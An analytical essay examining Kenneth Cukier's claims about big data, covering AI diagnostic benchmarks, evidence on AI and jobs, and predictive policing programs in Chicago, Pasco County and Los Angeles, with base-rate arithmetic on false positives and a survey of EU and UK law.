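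Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, criticized an earlier version of the study for testing only 21 physicians and barring them from using textbooks or consulting colleagues. The new version partly addresses this by giving physicians access to references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without references scored 22 percent, so references helped them considerably but closed less than a quarter of the gap with the AI system. The study still did not include teams of specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard.

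The cases were simulations. In the 2025 version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the doctor or AI began with a short summary and had to request everything else from a separate AI model that held the case file. If a test was missing from the file, that model could invent a result without disclosing that it was invented.

The result clearly shows who asks better questions and reasons better from the answers, because everyone faced the same case and the correct diagnosis is on record. But a simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or show signs of illness that the file omits, and the diagnosis doesn't affect anyone's health. Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston but has not given a start date.

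Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI model on real emergency records. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The messy records were not cleaned up for the test, which addresses one criticism of simulations. But the model worked only from text, and Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that none of the researchers think the results justify replacing doctors.

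### The technician and the horse

Cukier bases his warning about jobs on a comparison between algorithms and the assembly line. He accepts that the Industrial Revolution eventually created more jobs than it destroyed. But he says it "wasn't very good if you were a horse," his example of how some kinds of job disappear for good.

The economist Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in 1983, when he argued that the role of human workers would shrink as that of horses had when tractors arrived. According to *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), by the economic historian Gregory Clark, the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924. Clark explains that every horse could have stayed in work at some wage, but that wage would not have covered the cost of its feed.

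Clark's dates don't fit Cukier's joke. The Industrial Revolution was good for horses, at least for their numbers, because railways and factories needed carts to move goods at either end of the journey. The engine that replaced horses came about a century later. This makes the comparison more worrying, because even if machines have created work for someone for a long time, the next machine may not.

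The main reply is that people, unlike horses, can move to new tasks. Horses offered little besides muscle, which engines came to supply more cheaply. David Autor and colleagues estimated in *New Frontiers* that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. This is strong evidence against the idea that the amount of work is fixed. It is weaker evidence about the future, because people will keep finding new work only if they stay better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. The estimate is also little comfort to a 55-year-old specialist whose old task has gone.

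Cukier conflates two claims here. Some occupations do vanish, but nearly everyone could still find other work. The comparison to horses implies the much stronger claim that the workers themselves become unnecessary, and nothing in the talk supports that. In the magazine, he asks whether graduates will go the way of horses and answers that it is "too early to say."

### Who has lost work so far

Cukier also says in the talk that a technician decides whether the tissue is cancerous. Laboratory staff fix, cut and stain the tissue, but a pathologist makes that decision. Cukier corrected this in the magazine, where he refers to a pathologist instead.

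Neither occupation has collapsed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 330,000 clinical laboratory technologists and technicians in 2014 and roughly 350,000 in 2024, and it expects slow growth over the following decade. Most of them test blood and other fluids, so the total is weak evidence about jobs involving biopsies. Metter and colleagues reported in 2019 that the number of pathologists in the United States fell from 15,568 in 2007 to 12,839 in 2017, though later researchers argued that this count missed thousands of pathologists with subspecialties. AI can't have caused the fall, since American regulators did not authorize the first AI program for detecting cancer on pathology slides until 2021. Browning and colleagues describe a shortage of pathologists, which makes time-saving software more likely to reduce the backlog of cases than the number of jobs.

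The clearest signs of harm are among young office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and found that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

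Interest rates also rose in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The pattern remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm and when they excluded technology companies. This makes these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out, because a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior accountants.

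Other researchers found almost no effect. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

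These findings can all be true. If firms stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff, the average worker's pay and hours barely change, and people in their early twenties are too small a group to shift the national mix of jobs much. Cukier warned about an established professional with a degree and a house, but the evidence so far suggests that the people more affected are those who would have been hired next. That evidence ends in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

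### What Cukier left to people

Cukier returned to the division of labor between people and machines in *Framers* (2021). He and his co-authors argue that people understand the world through "frames," simplified models of how it works. They say frames are useful because people can think in terms of causes, imagine how things could be otherwise, and limit that imagination to what is possible. They also argue that data can't supply a frame, because someone has to decide what the data is about.

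Their medical example is halicin, an antibiotic that researchers at MIT found with machine learning. The book credits the scientists for the discovery, whereas headlines credited the AI. The scientists trained the model on data about whether molecules stopped bacteria from growing, then looked for candidates unlike existing antibiotics. C-Path fits this account well. The computer found the three signs in the stroma only because Beck and colleagues had chosen to predict survival and to measure the stroma.

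The argument has held up less well as a forecast of which work will stay with people. MAI-DxO starts with a short summary of a patient and, on its own, generates possible diagnoses, questions to ask and tests to distinguish between the diagnoses. That is much of what the book means by framing, although people still set the goal.

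## Predictive policing and punishment before the act

Cukier accepts that it makes sense to use records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. But he worries that police will go on to make forecasts about individuals, using their school transcripts, employment, credit scores, web browsing and whether they are up late at night. He adds that a Fitbit, a wristband that tracks exercise and sleep, might one day show that its wearer has aggressive thoughts. The police could then hold people to account before they have acted, as in the film *Minority Report*, in which officers arrest future murderers.

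Predictive policing covers forecasts of where crimes will happen (place-based) and of who will commit or be victims of them (person-based). Chicago's police had been scoring individuals since 2012, two years before the talk, though Cukier presents person-based forecasting as something still to come.

### From privacy to free will

Cukier says that privacy was the main challenge when data was scarce, and that the challenge now will be "safeguarding free will." He doesn't explain the shift in the talk, but he and his co-author had explained it a year earlier in *Tackling Global Problems with Big Data*, a discussion at the London think tank Chatham House (Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier, 2013). Privacy law mostly relies on people's consent when an organization collects their data, and that consent can't cover the unforeseen reuse that Cukier praises in the talk. They therefore proposed making organizations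 accountable for how they use data. For example, a school can properly hold a pupil's grades, but a problem arises when a sheriff uses them to predict crime.

Privacy is still a central problem. In their 2013 essay, Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger themselves expected it to become "an even bigger worry."

The essay also contains a harder case than any in the talk. Suppose social workers could predict with 95 percent accuracy which teenage girls would become pregnant, or which boys would drop out of school. It would seem wrong not to help them, but Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger argue that even help can amount to a penalty, because it may stigmatize the teenager, and that a penalty before any act obliterates "the sanctity of free will."

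This confuses a prediction with what people do with it. Suppose a teacher correctly predicts that 95 of 100 pupils will skip their homework. Those 95 still choose to skip it. The injustice comes only if the teacher gives all 100 detention the day before. That is unjust to all of them, including the 95, because none of them has done anything yet. It would be unjust even if free will were an illusion, because the case against early punishment rests on the rule that people answer for what they have done.

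*Should We Use Big Data To Punish Crimes Before They're Committed?* (2013), an extract from the book in Popular Science, gives the same rule and adds that punishing predicted acts denies people's capacity for moral choice. This objection has some merit, because a person in a cell has lost the chance to decide otherwise. But an offer of help that a girl can refuse takes no choice away from her, and may give her some she didn't have. Stigma is a real harm, and in a video for the website Big Think Cukier suggests that a label might even push a teenager toward the predicted behavior. That is a reason for care, but it doesn't make an after-school job a punishment, and a school can reduce the stigma by keeping the prediction private or offering everyone the same help.

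Cukier also overstated how new the problem was. In NPR's *The 'Big Data' Revolution*, an interview about the book, he said that no system had ever taken steps against people based on their propensity to act. Yet the book mentions that parole boards in more than half of American states use such predictions. Those boards deal with people already convicted, which is an important difference, but they keep some prisoners locked up because of what they might do.

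### Why most people flagged would be innocent

Forecasts about individuals also have an arithmetical problem. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents will commit a certain crime in the next year. A tool flags 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else.

| | Will offend | Will not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
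| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,750 people flagged, or 14 percent, would have offended. The other 4,950 are false positives, people whom the tool flags wrongly. They outnumber the offenders because 5 percent of a very large group is more than 80 percent of a small one. In general:

share of flagged people who will offend = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of the population who will offend, s is the share of future offenders the tool flags, and f is the share of everyone else it flags. The share f would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent for even half of the flagged people to be future offenders.

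The same calculation undermines an example in the Big Think video. Cukier imagines a prediction, with "98 percent statistical accuracy," that a teenager will shoplift within a year. The teenager can reply that he will be among the 2 percent who don't. But suppose the tool is right about 98 percent of future shoplifters and 98 percent of everyone else, and that one teenager in 100 will shoplift. Out of 100,000 teenagers, it would flag 980 who will shoplift and 1,980 who won't, so 67 percent of those flagged, rather than 2 percent, would not shoplift. If one teenager in five shoplifts, however, the tool would be right about 92 percent of those it flags. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how common the behavior is, since a tool that never flags anyone is 99 percent accurate in a population where 1 percent offend.

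### Chicago's list

In March 2013, Chicago's police put 426 people on a Strategic Subjects List of those at highest risk of gun violence. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this first version. The model behind it counted a person's links to homicide victims through past arrests. If the police had once arrested Ann together with Bob, and someone later murdered Bob, Ann had a first-degree link. If the police had separately arrested Bob with Carl, and someone later murdered Carl, Ann had a second-degree link.

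Three of the victims in the following year's 405 homicides were on the list. They made up 0.7 percent of the people listed, while 0.4 percent of people who had such links but weren't on the list were killed. The difference is in the right direction, but three deaths are too few to show much.

People on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed than similar people who weren't on it, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers had looked through the list for suspects, although the model was designed to find likely victims. The arrest finding rests on only nine arrests and a comparison that was not randomized, and some or all of those arrested may have been guilty. Saunders and colleagues accept that the list may have helped the police find more perpetrators.

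The disappointing result may reflect how the police used the list more than the quality of the forecast. District commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the management presentations that the researchers watched. Hollywood took this view in an interview reported by Fortune (2016). The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016) objected that the study covered an obsolete version of the list, and described the fifth version as more than three times as accurate. According to the model's developers, 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be an impressive forecast for such a rare event, though it would still be wrong about 71 of every 100 people.

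Nobody independent checked that improvement at the time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the police nor their outside evaluator had assessed versions two to five. By then the program had grown to score anyone whom the police had arrested in the previous four years, and 399,412 people had a score by July 2018. Shooting victims with no arrests got no score. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One officer thought that everyone with a score was a gang member, but the police's own records identified 16 percent as gang members.

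The model also counted arrests that never led to a conviction. If officers had visited someone because of their score, police rules allowed prosecutors to bring harsher charges after any later arrest. This is close to what Cukier feared, although the harsher treatment still required a new arrest. The department ended the program in November 2019.

### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further, giving people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised a person's score, even as a witness or victim. Analysts then chose about 100 "prolific offenders" by hand, and deputies visited them at home repeatedly. A former deputy summarized the instructions as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* found that the office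 had targeted almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18, and counted more than 12,500 visits. Deputies went to one 15-year-old's home at least 21 times in about four months. They fined families for overgrown grass and missing house numbers.

The sheriff's office credited the program with a fall in burglaries and thefts. But property crime fell by a similar amount in the seven largest neighboring jurisdictions, while violent crime rose only in Pasco.

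The office also kept a secret list of 420 schoolchildren it thought might "fall into a life of crime." The Tampa Bay Times found that the office had combined police files with grades, attendance and discipline records from the schools, and child-welfare records from the state. A single D, three absences in a quarter, or being a victim of abuse was enough to label a child "at risk" in one of 16 categories. The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and other support, and that the list also covered children at risk of becoming victims. Its manual, however, described the purpose in five places as finding likely criminals, and encouraged school officers to collect intelligence from students. This is a real example of the essay's hard case, and it suggests that the person offering help in such programs should not also be looking for reasons to make an arrest.

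Darlene Deegan, whose son was on the prolific offender list, faced three years of visits and $3,000 in fines. She and three other residents sued in 2021, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The sheriff settled on the eve of trial in December 2024, for $105,000 according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff's Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*, and promised never to revive the program. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), an account from the plaintiffs' law firm, lists three constitutional violations that the sheriff admitted: deputies had gone beyond what any caller may do at a stranger's door, interfered with family relationships, and restricted people's liberty without due process. All three concern the visits, and the sheriff did not concede that forecasting is unlawful.

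Pasco's lists show that Cukier was right about school records. He was also nearly right about "up late at night", since the school list drew on breaches of the county's youth curfew. His other examples were less accurate as predictions about policing. Risk assessments such as COMPAS, which American courts use, do include questions about work and money, but they are for people already charged or convicted. Police in Durham, England, tried a tool for deciding which suspects could enter a rehabilitation program. One version used neighborhood consumer profiles from the credit company Experian, but not individual credit scores. Pasco's analysts read Facebook pages to help with investigations, but the published scoring method did not include web browsing.

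No police force is publicly known to have used fitness trackers to predict crime, though detectives have used tracker data as evidence after a murder. The closest thing to detecting aggressive thoughts was FAST, a US Department of Homeland Security project that began in 2007 and tried to spot terrorists from their vital signs and body language. The department reported 70 percent accuracy in tests. Because so few travelers are terrorists, nearly everyone it flagged would have been innocent.

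### Forecasting places

Cukier does not object to place-based forecasts, but they can fail too. The best-known American product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey. Each specified a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet across. Fewer than 100 predictions, under half a percent, matched a reported crime.

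That figure makes the software look worse than it was. It issued about 80 predictions a day, while Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in almost ten months. Even if it had predicted each of those crimes exactly once, its success rate would have been only 1.4 percent. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) found that the software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10 percent, which is a more telling figure. Whether that is good depends on how many an experienced officer with a map would have predicted, which The Markup did not test. The Plainfield data also cannot show whether the predictions would have prevented crime, because the city's police say they never used them to direct patrols.

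A trial in Los Angeles did make both comparisons. George Mohler and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned each day's patrols to places chosen by either the software or the department's analysts. The software predicted roughly twice as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols based on its predictions cut crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols based on the analysts' predictions had no significant effect. This is the strongest evidence in favor of such tools, though some of the researchers had founded PredPol. In Shreveport, Louisiana, an experiment by Priscillia Hunt and colleagues (2014) found that predictions did not reduce property crime compared with ordinary crime mapping. The software may help when a department acts on it, but two trials with conflicting results are not enough to establish that.

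A forecast about a place can also lead to responses other than more policing. When an analysis in Newark, New Jersey, showed that many serious assaults happened around vacant lots, a housing organization used it to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

### Who gets flagged

People are unlikely to be equally exposed to bad predictions, though Cukier's warning treats them as if they were. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed why in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran PredPol's published algorithm on police-recorded drug crimes in Oakland, California, and compared the results with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer, largely nonwhite districts, where the police had already made most of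 their drug arrests. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offenses a month, and the police detect 20 in the first and 10 in the second because they patrol the first more heavily. Software trained on these records sends extra patrols to the first district. If the patrols then detect 20 percent more offenses there, the count becomes 24 to 10, which makes the software even more likely to send patrols back. Lum and Isaac simulated this for Oakland and found that the algorithm assigned increasingly high odds of crime to the districts it had already chosen. The Facebook vaccine survey also had sampling bias, but here the forecast affects which data are collected next.

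PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes and that it used victims' reports instead of arrests. That is a good answer to the strongest version of the problem, because burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. A 2018 study in Los Angeles by PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues also found that using the software did not significantly change the racial mix of arrests. But victims' reports are also biased, because Black, Latino and poorer Americans are more likely to report crimes. In an earlier investigation of 38 cities and counties, The Markup found that the software disproportionately sent officers to the neighborhoods where these groups live.

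Person-based scores that rely on arrests cannot be defended in this way. Chicago's police stressed that their model never used race, but the Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the racial makeup of the people with scores mirrored that of the people the police arrested. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, objected that the people with scores were disproportionately people of color.

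The talk does not mention any of this, and the book only expresses the hope that big data will make profiling "less discriminatory, and more individualized." The omission is serious because concern about unequal treatment, more than about free will, has driven most of the opposition to these tools. According to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*, Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after years of criticism over racial bias and civil liberties. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that year, and Oakland followed in 2021. Cukier was still right to worry about free will. The Tampa Bay Times found no sign that Pasco's main program singled people out by race, and even a perfectly even-handed version of it would have punished families for crimes that nobody had committed.

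### The law since 2025

The European Union has put something close to Cukier's principle into law. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of its AI Act has banned AI systems that predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. According to the act's preamble, people should "always be judged on their actual behaviour," which is almost the wording of the 2013 book.

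The ban is narrow and may not cover a system that also considers other facts about a person. It does not cover tools that help officers assess someone's part in a crime when objective evidence already links them to it. Forecasts about places are generally still legal. Chicago's model would be a difficult case, because its makers could argue that past arrests and shootings are facts about conduct, and its critics could answer that using them to score strangers is profiling. Pasco's points system might also be allowed, because the act does not cover software that merely follows rules people wrote, and a lawyer for the Pasco families described the program as "a glorified Excel spreadsheet."

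Britain, which is outside the EU, has no equivalent ban. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, that used police and government records on 100,000 to 500,000 people. The documents list mental health, addiction and self-harm data among the information to be shared. The ministry said the project was only research and used data only on people with at least one conviction.

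False alarms would make up a much larger share of the people flagged here than in the earlier example. Suppose that 500 of 500,000 people would kill someone within a year, which is close to the annual number of homicides in all of England and Wales. A tool with the same error rates as before would flag 400 of them and 24,975 other people, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be future killers.

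The British government is also paying for place-based forecasts. In August 2025 it announced £4 million for work on an interactive crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to predict where knife crime and other offenses are likely. Amnesty International UK reported in *Automated Racism* (2025) that almost three-quarters of UK police forces had used predictive tools, most of them place-based, and that 11 forces had used tools that assess individuals. In January 2026 the Home Office promised more than £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a new national center to develop and test it.
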